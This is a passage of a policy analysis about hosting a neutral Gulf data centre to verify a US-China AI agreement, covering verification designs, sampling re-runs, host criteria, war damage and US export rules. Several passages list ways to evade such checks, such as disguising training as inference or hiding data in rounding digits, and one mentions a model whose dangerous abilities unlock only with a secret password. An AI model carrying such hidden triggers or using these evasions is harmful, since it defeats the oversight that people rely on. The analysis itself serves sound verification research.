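A treaty with all these clauses would still leave any American chips in the building under American export controls. By granting immunity, Saudi Arabia would promise not to use its own powers, but it cannot waive Washington's licence rules. If Humain handed some of its licensed chips to a Chinese private hub in the same building, the change of user could require a new licence even if the chips stayed where they were. The draft does not seem to contradict this, since, according to Meenagh and colleagues, guest countries would have to ensure that their hubs respected restrictions on the use of technology.

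Some analysts nevertheless expected the law to help Saudi Arabia get restricted chips, according to Computer Weekly. The argument holds for hubs under American law. According to EnterpriseAM's summary, Bloomberg suggested in May 2025 that data embassies could let the United States control computing power in the kingdom and keep advanced military AI from reaching China through companies such as Humain. Washington might well license more chips for a data centre where its own law applied, but that data centre would be less neutral than an ordinary Saudi one.

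Immunity would make it harder for a Chinese hub to get a US licence for its chips. American officials who wanted to check how the hub was using them could not ask Saudi authorities to let them in, because Saudi Arabia would have given up its own right to enter. Without inspections, Washington would have little reason to grant the licence.

The shared room would therefore need a commitment from the United States as well as from the host. Washington would have to license the equipment for joint use, allow Chinese inspectors to examine it and promise to license replacements for as long as the treaty lasted. The two powers could rely less on that promise by choosing less advanced chips, if the site's technical design allowed it.

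## 2025: designs for a data centre both powers could inspect

A joint site might be able to use less advanced chips, depending on what the two governments asked it to compute. In 2025 researchers published several designs for checking an AI agreement between rival states. The most detailed includes a neutral data centre that both sides inspect. The centre's calculations could be far smaller than the training runs it would check.

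### What a state would have to prove

If the United States promised not to train models above an agreed size, Chinese inspectors could count the chips in a Texas data centre and measure its electricity use, and still not know whether it had kept the promise. Forbidden training and permitted work use the same basic arithmetic, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out, and an operator might disguise training as inference by running it 20% slower. Someone would have to examine the code, the data and the model itself to be certain.

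The United States would want to keep all of these secret. The code contains the developers' discoveries, and a military model might reveal how the armed forces plan to use it. China would want to keep its tests secret as well, because they would lose much of their value if American engineers could see them first and train a model to pass them.

In July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues, a team led from the University of Oxford, addressed this problem in *Verification for International AI Governance*. The paper deliberately assumes difficult conditions: developers can spread training over many small data centres, better algorithms quickly make the same compute more powerful, and a treaty might cover even the secret AI work of armed forces and intelligence agencies. A design that works under these conditions should also work for an easier agreement, such as one limited to commercial models,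 but meeting them makes the design complicated.

### From a training run to a yes-or-no answer

If China wanted to check an American training run in Texas, the Oxford scheme would use the data centre where the run takes place and a neutral one in a third country. Both would be mutually verified data centres, meaning that China and the United States have examined the hardware and software and so trust the results.

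Chinese inspectors would compare the building in Texas, its chips and its wiring with what the United States had declared. They would spend a lot of time there at first, then return for random checks, to follow up suspicions or to watch the operator replace equipment. Between visits, cameras, acoustic detectors and other sensors would detect tampering with the machines without revealing what they were calculating. Even with a neutral site, therefore, both governments would still have to accept foreign inspectors at home.

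During the run, equipment in Texas would produce a stream of cryptographic commitments, each a short string calculated from a record of the run, and send them to China. The United States would keep the full record. The commitments would not disclose it, but they would no longer match if anyone later altered it.

Harack and colleagues describe two ways to make these commitments. One uses confidential computing, a feature of recent AI chips that shields data from people with access to the machine and lets the chip report which code it ran. The other puts recording devices in the network between groups of chips. The two methods could run together, so a cheater would have to defeat both.

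The United States would later encrypt the records and send them to the neutral site. If the site had no outside connection, couriers could bring the files and the decryption keys separately. Computers there would recalculate the commitments and compare them with the strings China already held. A match would show that these were the original records from Texas, not an edited version.

**Testing.** Software at the site would then check the records against the treaty. It might add up the compute, search the training data for banned material or test whether the finished model could help make a weapon. Both governments could review the code before it ran, while the American model and the Chinese test questions stayed hidden. The site could also repeat parts of the training to see whether they led to the declared result. The Oxford report mentions repeating the training only briefly, but other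 designs rely on it more.

Both governments would receive the same result. In the strictest version, each judgement would release a single bit, enough to show whether the run complied. The site would then delete the American data in a way both sides could confirm.

The two countries would have to negotiate when to release their records. The United States might want to wait months, so that its records would be less useful if they leaked. China would want them quickly, because a forbidden model could already be in use by the time it learned of the breach. One alternative is to lock the training hardware until the neutral site has approved the plan for the run. That would prevent some breaches, but it would give whoever issued the approvals some control over the other side's chips.

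The scheme cannot by itself check a model that uses the internet while it works, because data can enter and leave through the sites the model visits. A prover might also smuggle data out of a monitored building in the last digits of ordinary numbers, where it would look like rounding error. A model with dangerous abilities that appear only when a user enters a secret password is harder still to detect, because it might pass every test at the neutral site.

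### Checking the inspector's tests

China could use its hidden tests to spy. Harack and colleagues give the example of a test of whether a model can recognise a particular camouflage pattern. Beijing would learn little about compliance from the result, but it could learn about a weakness in the American armed forces. The United States would therefore want to test the tests, and China might then worry about what the Americans were looking for. An appendix to the Oxford report compares this to the political problem of who watches the watchers.

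The appendix offers partial remedies. Assessors from neutral countries might see more of the private material than either rival would show the other. Several states could write their own tests for the same rule and investigate any that gave very different results. The site could also randomly replace parts of a hidden test with published equivalents, to check whether the test still behaved as its designers had declared.

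Commitments could help here too. China would have to commit to its test before learning how the United States planned to check it. If the test had a hidden purpose, China would have to risk discovery or raise suspicion by refusing a reasonable check. But each American check would become known once used, so the United States would need a steady supply of new ones. Harack and colleagues do not claim to have solved the problem. Their remedies would make abuse harder and more embarrassing, which may be enough for commercial models but perhaps not for military ones.

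Even yes-or-no answers reveal some information, and a long series of them about the training code could together describe it fairly well. The prover could refuse any question it thought too revealing, but a treaty would probably also need to limit how many questions the verifier could ask.

When software gives an unclear result, human assessors may have to check for themselves. They would remember what they saw, whereas a computer's memory can be wiped. The Oxford report suggests barring assessors from working for any government or leading AI company for some years afterwards. In an extreme case, they might have to live and work in isolation for years, which the report considers unworkable in most situations. Microsoft and Huawei already have a milder arrangement, in which governments can examine source code in controlled rooms.

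### Where the checks should happen

The other main proposals use many of these tools but put them in different places. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, each meant to provide evidence of compliance even if the others fail. One layer uses security features inside the chips. Two use devices outside the chips, which either record the traffic between them or measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies.

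Baker and colleagues want the measurements analysed on small "trusted clusters" of computers that both sides can physically secure. A cluster could in principle be in the United States or China, as long as both governments trusted the security around it. The case for a third country is that the host country controls which people and equipment reach the building and can monitor signals coming out of it.

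*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also describes a data centre that both sides trust, but calls it "a tall order". It proposes another method that avoids this problem, in which operators would divide their chips into small groups, of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The chips could still run models that answer users' questions in text, but they could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors could confirm this from the wiring and the network equipment, without seeing any code.

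Limiting the speed of the data centre's outside connection may be one of the quickest methods to introduce, but it is blunt. Harack and colleagues cite calculations that the connection might have to be as slow as one megabit per second to make forbidden training about 100 times as difficult. That would hamper permitted work with images and video, and even a model would have to be loaded another way. A new training method that needed less communication could also defeat the limit.

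The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in November 2025, would require checks at the facilities that house AI chips. No one could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. The higher threshold is below the estimated training compute of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, so inspectors would have to monitor work that many companies now do.

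| Proposal | Where checks happen | Who holds the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Harack and colleagues | At the prover's data centre, then at a neutral one | The prover keeps its own; a neutral body runs the shared site |
| Baker and colleagues | At the data centres, with analysis in small trusted clusters | Owners keep their chips; both sides secure the clusters |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Mostly at the data centres; re-runs at a trusted one | Operators keep their chips |
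| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | In monitored facilities | Operators, with inspectors present |

A neutral site, in the Gulf or elsewhere, is most useful if the United States and China would let foreign inspectors examine their hardware but not their code. If they would allow neither, the site would have no trustworthy records to examine, because nobody would have checked the recording equipment in their own data centres. If they would allow both, as a state that joined MIRI's treaty might have to, inspectors could do much of the work in those data centres.

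These proposals agree partly because some of the same people worked on them. Aaron Scher, of MIRI, contributed to three of the four, and Miles Brundage, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, to two. None of the institutions listed in the Oxford report is Chinese. Chinese engineers might reject a device that these researchers consider safe, or want protection against an attack the researchers have not thought of.

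The Oxford team also considers moving AI training itself to neutral territory, so that the verification site would host the training under supervision. Records would not have to leave the building for checking, and inspectors would have fewer places to watch. The chips would also give each state a reason to stay in the agreement, since a state that left could lose those it had placed abroad. Harack and colleagues suggest that rivals could move compute in matching steps as their confidence grew. A host with gigawatts of electricity would have an advantage under this plan, but the United States and China would each be putting valuable machines where a third state could seize them.

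Engineers could also use a neutral site to examine equipment before either side installs it, which would need hardly any compute. If American engineers tested a recording device alone, their Chinese colleagues might fear that they had altered it, and vice versa. The two teams could avoid this problem by testing the device together. American and Soviet technical teams set a precedent during the Cold War by jointly developing and testing tools for nuclear verification.

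### What engineers had already built

In July 2025, Baker and colleagues reported that many of the tools they described had yet to be built or tested against determined attackers. The unfinished work included the trusted clusters, suitable network recorders and power sensors, and software to analyse the results. Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify detailed rules about data-centre computing, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

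Confidential computing was further along, because Nvidia already offered it on the H100. In the Oxford scheme, only the neutral site strictly needs this feature, since network recorders could replace it at the prover's data centre. The site could therefore run many of its tests on H100s instead of the newest chips. But nobody had shown that the feature would withstand a state with physical access to the hardware and plenty of time.

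The chips are also difficult to trust. Inspectors cannot check the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so China could not be certain that an Nvidia chip had no hidden function, and the United States would have the same doubt about Huawei's. Adding new security features to the chips would take years and require the manufacturers to open closely guarded designs. A simpler device beside the chip is easier to trust, because an older type of factory could make it while both sides watched. Harack and colleagues think some devices outside the chip might need only several months of concentrated work, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* allows up to two years to design and test a more ambitious version in a tamper-proof case.

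Using several independent methods would make cheating harder. The Oxford report gives the example of two systems that a cheat could defeat with probabilities of 20% and 5%. If their weaknesses are unrelated, the chance of defeating both is 1%. But the weaknesses might well be related, since a corrupt guard could let someone tamper with both systems if they were in the same building.

Security is the biggest obstacle to the neutral data centre. Harack and colleagues think construction could start at once, but they know of no public solution that would reliably protect the sensitive data it would hold. They cite a RAND study which found that few institutions, if any, could withstand a sustained attack by the most capable states. A site holding American and Chinese secrets would attract such attacks, and letting both sides inspect it would make it harder to defend. A small, specialised building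 with no outside connection should be easier to protect than a commercial campus, but inspectors would then need another way to monitor it from a distance.

### How small a site could be

Re-running samples of a training run could require very little compute. The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from any of these papers. Divide a run into 100,000 equal segments and suppose that the prover has falsified the records of 1% of them, or 1,000. The site chooses 300 segments at random and re-runs them. Each choice has a 99% chance of landing on an honest segment, so the chance of missing the fraud every time is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The chance of catching at least one false segment is therefore:

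1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

The re-runs would use 0.3% of the original run's compute. If the original run took 100,000 chips 100 days, 300 of the same chips working as efficiently could complete the re-runs in another 100 days. At the power draw Reuters reported for GB300 servers, those 300 chips would need about 0.6 MW before cooling, compared with about 194 MW for the original run.

A bigger run would not need more samples. If it had a million segments and 1% were false, re-running 300 of them would still catch the fraud about 95% of the time. A verification site can therefore be small, and a country would not need gigawatts of power to host one. The site would need extra machines for other tests and for breakdowns, but it would still be smaller than a commercial campus.

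Sampling is much less likely to catch a small fraud. If only 0.1% of the segments were false, 300 re-runs would have about a 26% chance of finding one, and a 95% chance would take about 3,000 re-runs. Sampling is therefore better suited to enforcing a limit on the size of training runs than a ban on particular data. A state hiding a lot of extra training would have to falsify many segments, but a few might be enough to teach a model something forbidden.

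The calculation assumes that the records are complete. The United States would have to seal them before anyone chose the samples, or it could falsify only the segments that it knew nobody would check. It would also have to keep enough saved copies of the model to restart the training at any segment. The choice of samples must be random, which the two governments could ensure by each supplying part of a random number. Baker and colleagues also list detecting code and data designed to pass a re-run while hiding something else as an open research problem.

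The re-runs must also be reproducible. Small differences between machines can change the result of a long calculation, and the most advanced chips may not yet be able to repeat one exactly, according to Harack and colleagues. The site could accept results within a margin, but a prover might hide changes inside it. Using the same type of chip as the original run would probably reduce the differences. That could mean checking American runs on Nvidia chips and many Chinese ones on Huawei's Ascend chips, although Washington opposes their use. Older chips would be good enough to test a finished model but perhaps not to repeat its training.

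Finally, sampling cannot find a data centre that the prover never declared. Baker and colleagues treat finding such sites as a separate task for intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and people who track chip supply. Inside a declared data centre, an operator could account for its chip-hours and show that too few were left for a forbidden run. But chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a dishonest operator could claim that forbidden work was repetition.

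### Six tests for a host

Harack and colleagues prefer a host that is not strongly aligned with either side. But alignment is hard to measure, and a formally neutral country could still be careless or easy to pressure. Six tests drawn from the designs are more practical.

1. Equal access for both inspectorates. American and Chinese inspectors need the same right to enter at the same notice, and both governments must receive results at the same moment. The host would have to issue visas and security passes to both teams even when one power asked it to delay the other. A treaty could set out these rights and the site's legal immunity, but its value would depend on how the host behaved during a dispute.

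2. Hardware both can examine. Each team must be able to inspect the equipment before use, take samples apart and watch every repair. The host would also have to let both of them examine the building. A new one would probably be easier, because they could watch its construction, whereas they would have to search every part of an existing data centre for hidden devices.

3. Freedom from either power's cut-off. Neither government should be able to stop the site by refusing an export licence, spare parts or a software update. No host can fully guarantee this while the best chips come from companies that answer to one of the two powers. A site with a few hundred chips could at least store a complete set of replacements, which would be much harder for a gigawatt campus.

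4. Protection from spying by the host. The Oxford report warns that a capable state with unrestricted physical access can undermine any hardware safeguard. The host's technicians should therefore never be alone with the machines, and in normal operation nothing should enter or leave without both guests' agreement. This is where an alliance does most harm, since the other power may suspect that the host would pass on anything it learned.

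5. Physical safety. An attack could stop the inspections and expose secret data in the wreckage. For this reason Harack and colleagues suggest that each government might keep the right to wipe or destroy the site's memory on its own authority. A second site in another country would let inspections continue after an attack, and would also make it harder for either host to demand favours by threatening to close its own.

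6. Agreed rules for exit. The host could seize the site by force, whatever the treaty said, so each guest needs to be able to erase its secrets quickly. The same right could help a cheat, because a government about to fail a check might wipe the evidence and blame an emergency. The treaty should therefore require it to submit the records again at another site within a fixed time, and count a refusal as a failed check. The host must also be willing to let the chips leave.

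## 2026: the war with Iran and the UAE's new export status

In March 2026, during the American war with Iran, Gulf data centres came under attack. The UAE fought on the American side, and in July Washington rewarded it with much better treatment under US export rules. These events raise questions about whether equipment at a joint US-Chinese site in Abu Dhabi would be physically safe, and whether American law would let Chinese officials near it.

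### The UAE joins the war

Emirati officials first lobbied Washington not to attack Iran, but changed course after the UAE was hit hardest by Iran's retaliatory drone attacks. Emirati forces then carried out dozens of airstrikes on Iran in coordination with the United States and Israel, intercepted hundreds of missiles and helped keep oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz. This account comes from *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times.

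The UAE was already an American defence partner, but fighting beside the United States is a much stronger commitment than holding that title. The fighting did not make the UAE an enemy of China, which was not a party to the war, and it need not affect trade between the two countries. A Chinese inspectorate would probably worry more about intelligence. Coordinating airstrikes presumably means sharing a lot of it, and the Emirati security services that work with the Americans might also guard a joint site.

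After the war began, Emirati officials asked the White House directly for better export status, according to the Journal. They pointed to India, whose trade terms had improved after it became a Major Defense Partner in 2016. An American official told the newspaper that the UAE had shown it was a reliable ally by deciding to fight. BIS also cited the UAE's "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, in the July rule.

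The UAE earned its new export status partly by taking a side in the war, which gives it a reason to be careful about acting as a neutral later. The war cannot be the whole explanation, since Emirati lobbying began under the Biden administration and the May 2025 framework had already promised large chip sales.

### What the strikes destroyed

EnterpriseAM reports that the March strikes hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in the UAE and damaged two of the company's zones there. A zone is a group of data centres kept separate from other groups so that a failure in one does not spread. Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps also claimed a strike on an Amazon data centre in Bahrain, which it accused of having "played a key role in providing intelligence to the US military". EnterpriseAM gives no independent evidence for the accusation.

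A joint site could easily attract the same suspicion. It would contain American equipment and officials, in a country that had bombed Iran, and its designers would have worked hard to hide its calculations from outsiders. The two governments could publish its location and purpose to reassure Iran, though this would also help potential attackers. Chinese staff might offer some protection, since Iran would presumably be reluctant to kill them.

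In September, six months after the strikes, AWS said it could not restore access to data and resources held only in one of its Emirati zones. Jesse Marks told EnterpriseAM that AWS can move services from a damaged facility to another data centre, typically abroad, but that a state running its own infrastructure may have nowhere to move its services.

A verification site would be even harder to replace after an attack. Many data centres could run its software, but neither government could trust the results because its engineers would not have inspected the machines. The only useful backup would be a second data centre that was already equipped and that both governments had inspected and verified before the attack.

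The hardware would also be harder to replace than the data, since the state being checked could send its training records again. After a strike, both teams would probably have to treat the surviving machines as suspect, because rescue workers would have been in the building and equipment would be scattered. Inspecting new machines might take months, during which a state could do a forbidden training run. Keeping jointly inspected spares outside the Gulf would shorten that delay.

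Ordinary site security would be expensive for such a small building. Security consultants put the cost of fencing, gatehouses and vehicle barriers at $5–20 million, according to EnterpriseAM. At Alexander's estimate of $10–20 billion per gigawatt, a 0.6 MW hall would cost about $6–12 million. These measures would not stop missiles, so both powers would depend on Emirati air defences.

Mohammed Soliman sees no reason for the war to stop construction, and notes that Ukraine has kept building computing infrastructure while under attack. That seems right for commercial campuses, whose owners can weigh the risk against the revenue. But the United States and China would have to judge a verification site by whether inspections could continue after an attack.

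### The July rule

BIS's rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, took effect on 10 July 2026 and appeared in the Federal Register four days later. BIS removed the UAE from Country Groups D:3 and D:4, which cover countries of concern for chemical and biological weapons and for missile technology. It added the UAE to A:5, alongside the closest US export-control partners.

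Much of the change concerns goods other than AI chips. Membership of A:5 gives the UAE access to more licence exceptions, which are standing permissions to ship certain goods without applying each time. The most generous, Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), covers military items, some satellites, and equipment for oil and gas production and civil nuclear power. The UAE gets less from STA than other members do, because BIS allows STA shipments only to Emirati recipients on an approved list.

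BIS deliberately kept a licence requirement for AI chips shipped to the UAE, unless the "ultimate consignee" (the final recipient) and all the end users are approved entities. The requirement comes from the Biden administration's abandoned diffusion rule, which is still in the regulations and requires a licence for the most advanced chips worldwide. BIS enforces that requirement only for certain destinations and for Chinese-headquartered companies. It would not normally apply to a country in A:5, so BIS made an exception to keep it for the UAE. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE*, a law firm's summary, criticises press coverage that described the hardware as simply licence-free for the UAE.

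The approved entities fall into three classes:

| Approved entities | AI chips without a licence | STA | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |

The government class excludes state-owned companies, contractors and organisations that receive government grants. MGX is in none of the three classes. BIS says only that it "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving MGX for semiconductors and servers, so the fund still needs a licence and BIS could refuse one.

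The rule does not limit how many chips an approved entity may buy, so while its approval lasts, G42 is no longer restricted to the 35,000 GB300s that Washington approved in November 2025. Other organisations can ask to join the list. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide each request, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser.

The government class may be more useful than G42 for a verification site, because an Emirati ministry could buy a few hundred chips without a licence and would face no deadline in April. But the exemption depends on who uses the chips as well as who receives them, so it might end as soon as a joint US–Chinese body began using them.

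### Will G42 become American?

BIS wrote in its explanation of the rule that G42 and Core42 must become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply to keep their approval, but it did not say what becoming a US company involves. Export-control experts had never seen such a requirement, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026). Registering in an American state might be enough, or BIS might expect American investors to own a majority. The article also raises the possibility of putting only the most sensitive parts of G42 under American control, with a separate board.

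A note to the regulation's list of approved companies ends the two approvals automatically on 6 April "absent subsequent notice by BIS", and doesn't mention the companies becoming American. Taken literally, this means that even if G42 became an American company, BIS would still have to act for its approval to continue. The law firm Covington reads the two passages together and concludes that the approvals will expire unless the companies become American first.

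There is no public sign that either company has begun to convert. In July the Journal, citing people familiar with the discussions, reported that Emirati officials had indicated a plan for G42 to become a US company owned mostly by American investors. In September Bloomberg reported exploratory talks about selling a majority stake, according to EnterpriseAM. In November G42 cited its American partners, shareholders and subsidiaries, but declined to comment further on "regulatory or corporate considerations".

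June Park, a Singapore-based political economist, expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the approval without restructuring. Core42 is expanding in the United States. It raised $550 million from HSBC in June, is enlarging a New York site from 18 MW to 60 MW and has leased another 20 MW in Minneapolis. These projects may help Core42's case with BIS, but its ownership remains the same.

Missing the deadline would hurt G42 but not ruin it. The company could apply to stay on the list or return to buying chips under individual licences, and the rule does not require it to give up chips it has already received. It therefore has a reason to buy as many as possible before April. A host planning a small site might similarly stock up on spare parts, although transferring them to a new user later could require a licence.

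Converting G42 into an American company would secure the supply of chips but make G42 much less neutral. It would probably have to follow American court orders and the export restrictions on US persons wherever it worked. If it ran the joint site, China would be dealing with a company from the country it wanted to check. An Emirati government agency would be a more plausible operator, though it would still belong to a US ally.

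### Saudi Arabia's narrower access

Saudi Arabia has no comparable status, and the July rule does not mention it. Park told EnterpriseAM that Humain holds a licence that "may be ephemeral" and that Washington can revoke for a particular product or user. She attributes the difference partly to defence ties, since only the UAE and India are Major Defense Partners, and partly to enforcement. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities against smuggling, and Park was not sure Humain had a similar arrangement. Timing may also matter, because Saudi Arabia reached its AI agreement with Washington six months after the UAE.

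The UAE's advantage is greatest for its government and for American companies there, whose approvals last until BIS changes the regulation. The advantage is smaller for G42, because its approval ends in April unless BIS acts. Humain's licence is easier to revoke, but no known requirement obliges Humain to become American. Neither company could promise China that a site would still receive American chips in five years.

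### Four ways China might use one site

Suppose Core42 has bought 350 GB300s without a licence and put them in a single hall in Abu Dhabi. China could take part in several ways, which the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) treat differently. In every case, Core42's exemption covers only approved end users, and BIS requires a licence to supply these chips to any entity whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, another D:5 country or Macau, wherever the entity itself is. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirms this licence requirement, and BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) adds that it also covers servers containing the chips.

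### A Chinese firm rents the Nvidia chips

For most of 2026 a Chinese company could probably have rented the hall over the internet without a licence. The EAR control exporting a chip, sending it on to another country, and transferring it to a new user or use within the same country. Remote rental usually involves none of these, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), a law-firm note from July. Senator Dave McCormick, who wants to change the law, had also said that BIS had "no authority to require a license" in such cases (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, 2025).

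BIS did claim some power over training. It warned in its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that a licence may be needed when chips will be used to train a model for a party headquartered in China. This applies if those involved know the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The warning covers suppliers, data-centre operators that transfer chips, and US persons who support the training. Covington points out that knowledge includes having reason to know, so Core42 could not protect itself by not asking how a model would be used. BIS also warned that it might put a foreign company on the Entity List for such training even if the company had broken no rule.

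The Commerce Department went further on 16 November 2026, when it issued an interim rule aimed at Chinese developers who rent restricted chips in overseas data centres, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, Eastland describes the rule as a first step towards blocking Chinese firms from clusters that could train advanced models. A Chinese firm therefore probably cannot rent a large part of the Abu Dhabi campus for training without permission. It is less clear whether the restrictions apply to renting 350 chips, or to inference.

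It is also uncertain whether a remote customer counts as an "end user" under the July rule. If so, Core42's exemption would not cover chips intended for a Chinese tenant, even without the November restrictions. BIS calls people who rent chips "remote end users" in another rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January to cover exports to China.

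Washington could license a particular tenant in Abu Dhabi on the conditions that its January rule sets for sending chips to China. Under that rule, applicants must list remote users from China and seven other places. Cloud providers must also commit not to pass model weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users without BIS's permission.

Congress may soon restrict this discretion. In early December its leaders cleared the AI Overwatch Act for inclusion in the annual defence bill. If passed, the Act would limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad, and the Commerce Department could waive those limits only as far as the Act allows.

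Nvidia itself will not sell to customers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese firms, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. One tenant in one small hall would not bring Core42 near that limit, but Core42 has other reasons for caution. On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List. Megaspeed had been accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China.

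### A Chinese inspector examines the hardware and firmware

Inspection matters most for an AI agreement, but the export rules mainly concern people who obtain goods or technology for their own use. An inspector might learn a great deal about how the chips work without taking anything away or running any programs.

Under the EAR, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national can count as exporting it to that person's country, even if nothing leaves the room. A Chinese official could probably count the servers, check serial numbers and measure electricity use without a licence. But BIS controls the software and technology for these chips as well as the chips, so the official would probably need a licence to read unpublished design documents or the source code of the firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware.

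Taking a chip apart is harder to classify, because the classification depends on how much controlled technology the inspector could learn from the chip. If the Chinese team took possession of the chip to test it, that would probably count as a transfer to a Chinese entity, and Core42 would need a licence. BIS might also treat an inspectorate with a permanent role at the site as an end user.

The inspector's employer also matters because BIS separately controls dealings with Chinese military-intelligence bodies, and approval under the July rule does not override those controls. But China would probably want people with security experience on its team, and American engineers would need legal protection before they could safely answer those inspectors' questions.

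The US Export Administration Regulations include a licence exception, GOV, that helps the International Atomic Energy Agency and the inspectors who enforce the Chemical Weapons Convention move equipment for their work. According to Covington, the UAE's move to Country Group A:5 widened what these inspectors can do under the exception. The Bureau of Industry and Security could use GOV as a model for a joint AI inspectorate, but the exception itself would not cover a Chinese government team, and it applies to inspectors' own equipment rather than access to someone else's chips.

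BIS could write such an exception quickly, because export-control rules are exempt from the usual public consultation. The July rule took effect on the day BIS released it. The next administration could withdraw the exception just as quickly, so China would have good reason to insist on a treaty.

BIS's current requirements for an independent tester would not satisfy China. Under the January rule, an outside laboratory must check samples from every shipment of Nvidia H200s or similar chips before they leave for China. The laboratory must have no financial stake in the sale, have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and be free of Chinese control. BIS may disqualify it at any time for any reason. This testing could catch an exporter who lies about a chip's performance, but it gives a Chinese verifier little protection against the American government.

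New tracking requirements could make joint inspection harder. At the end of November Nvidia announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report chips' locations for US government audits. The Chip Security Act, also cleared for the defence bill, would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. China would be unlikely to accept American tracking software in a sealed verification hall, and chips with no outside connection could not transmit their location. Regular counts by both inspectorates might work as a substitute if Washington agreed to treat them as inventory monitoring.

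### A Chinese state body co-owns the site

If Core42 instead moved the chips into a new company that it owned jointly with a Chinese state body, that company would need a licence whatever the size of the Chinese share, because it would not be on BIS's approved list.

BIS would then have to decide whether the company had a Chinese ultimate parent. A Chinese majority stake would probably give it one, and a small minority stake probably would not. The May 2026 guidance does not settle whether an equal partnership would, and that is the structure the two powers would most likely choose for a neutral site.

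With a Chinese parent, the company would face a presumption of denial, meaning BIS expects to refuse the application unless there is a strong reason to approve it. Since January 2026 BIS has reviewed exports of H200s and similar chips from the United States to users in China case by case, provided the exporter meets certain conditions. But it has kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned entities in other countries. On paper, a Chinese state body therefore has a better chance of getting H200s in Beijing than in a jointly owned hall in Abu Dhabi where American officials could monitor the chips. The GB300 is too powerful for case-by-case review in either place.

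The Beijing route has been less useful in practice. By 11 May, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe, but none had shipped. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

The partners could try to avoid a transfer by letting the Chinese body own part of the building while Core42 kept the chips. BIS might accept this or conclude that a landlord who controlled access to the building was an end user. Washington could license either structure. It could also put the joint company on the approved list, but that alone would not remove the separate controls on Chinese end users.

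This arrangement seems the least worth pursuing of the four. Owning shares would not make the chips any easier for China to trust, and a treaty could give Chinese inspectors the right to enter even if China owned no shares.

### The site runs Huawei Ascend chips

American law would still apply to the site if it used Huawei's chips. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) warned companies everywhere about the risks of using advanced Chinese AI chips, and named the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to buy, use, store, transport or service an item subject to the EAR if they know that a violation has occurred in connection with it.

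BIS reasons that these chips were probably designed with American software or made with equipment based on American technology. Producing them would then have required licences that the companies involved probably did not have. The penalties for using them could include fines, imprisonment and loss of export privileges. Losing export privileges would be especially serious for Core42, which buys American chips for the rest of its business.

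The extent of the ban is uncertain. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that any use of Ascend chips was a violation, but the guidance describes only a risk of one. *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (Lichtenbaum, 2025) describes the guidance as notice from BIS that the chips were likely made in breach of the rules. Core42 could in theory ask Huawei to show that BIS had authorised their production. The guidance does not cover Chinese chips below the EAR's performance threshold, some of which might be good enough for simple tests of a finished model.

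BIS has promised not to take enforcement action against anyone who obtains one of these chips solely to analyse its capabilities, including through destructive testing. American and Emirati engineers could therefore take an Ascend chip apart in Abu Dhabi, but the promise would not cover using a rack of them to repeat a Chinese training run. The promise also lets American inspectors study Huawei's hardware more freely than Chinese inspectors can study Nvidia's.

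Washington could remove the obstacle by authorising a fixed number of Ascend chips for the site, or by extending its promise to cover verification. Either would be a fairly small concession, because the chips are Chinese and using them in Abu Dhabi need not give China any American technology. American officials might still object that an approved Ascend installation in the Gulf would advertise Huawei's products. But some exception may be unavoidable if checking Chinese training runs accurately requires the type of chip they used.

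### The argument over the July rule

US officials justify the rule by pointing to the UAE's record as an ally and its controls against smuggling. BIS describes the UAE as a regional leader in controlling strategic trade and as a source of more than $1 trillion in investment in the United States. The Commerce Department cited the country's commitment to preventing the "diversion and misuse" of American technology. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the change was one of the administration's most significant achievements.

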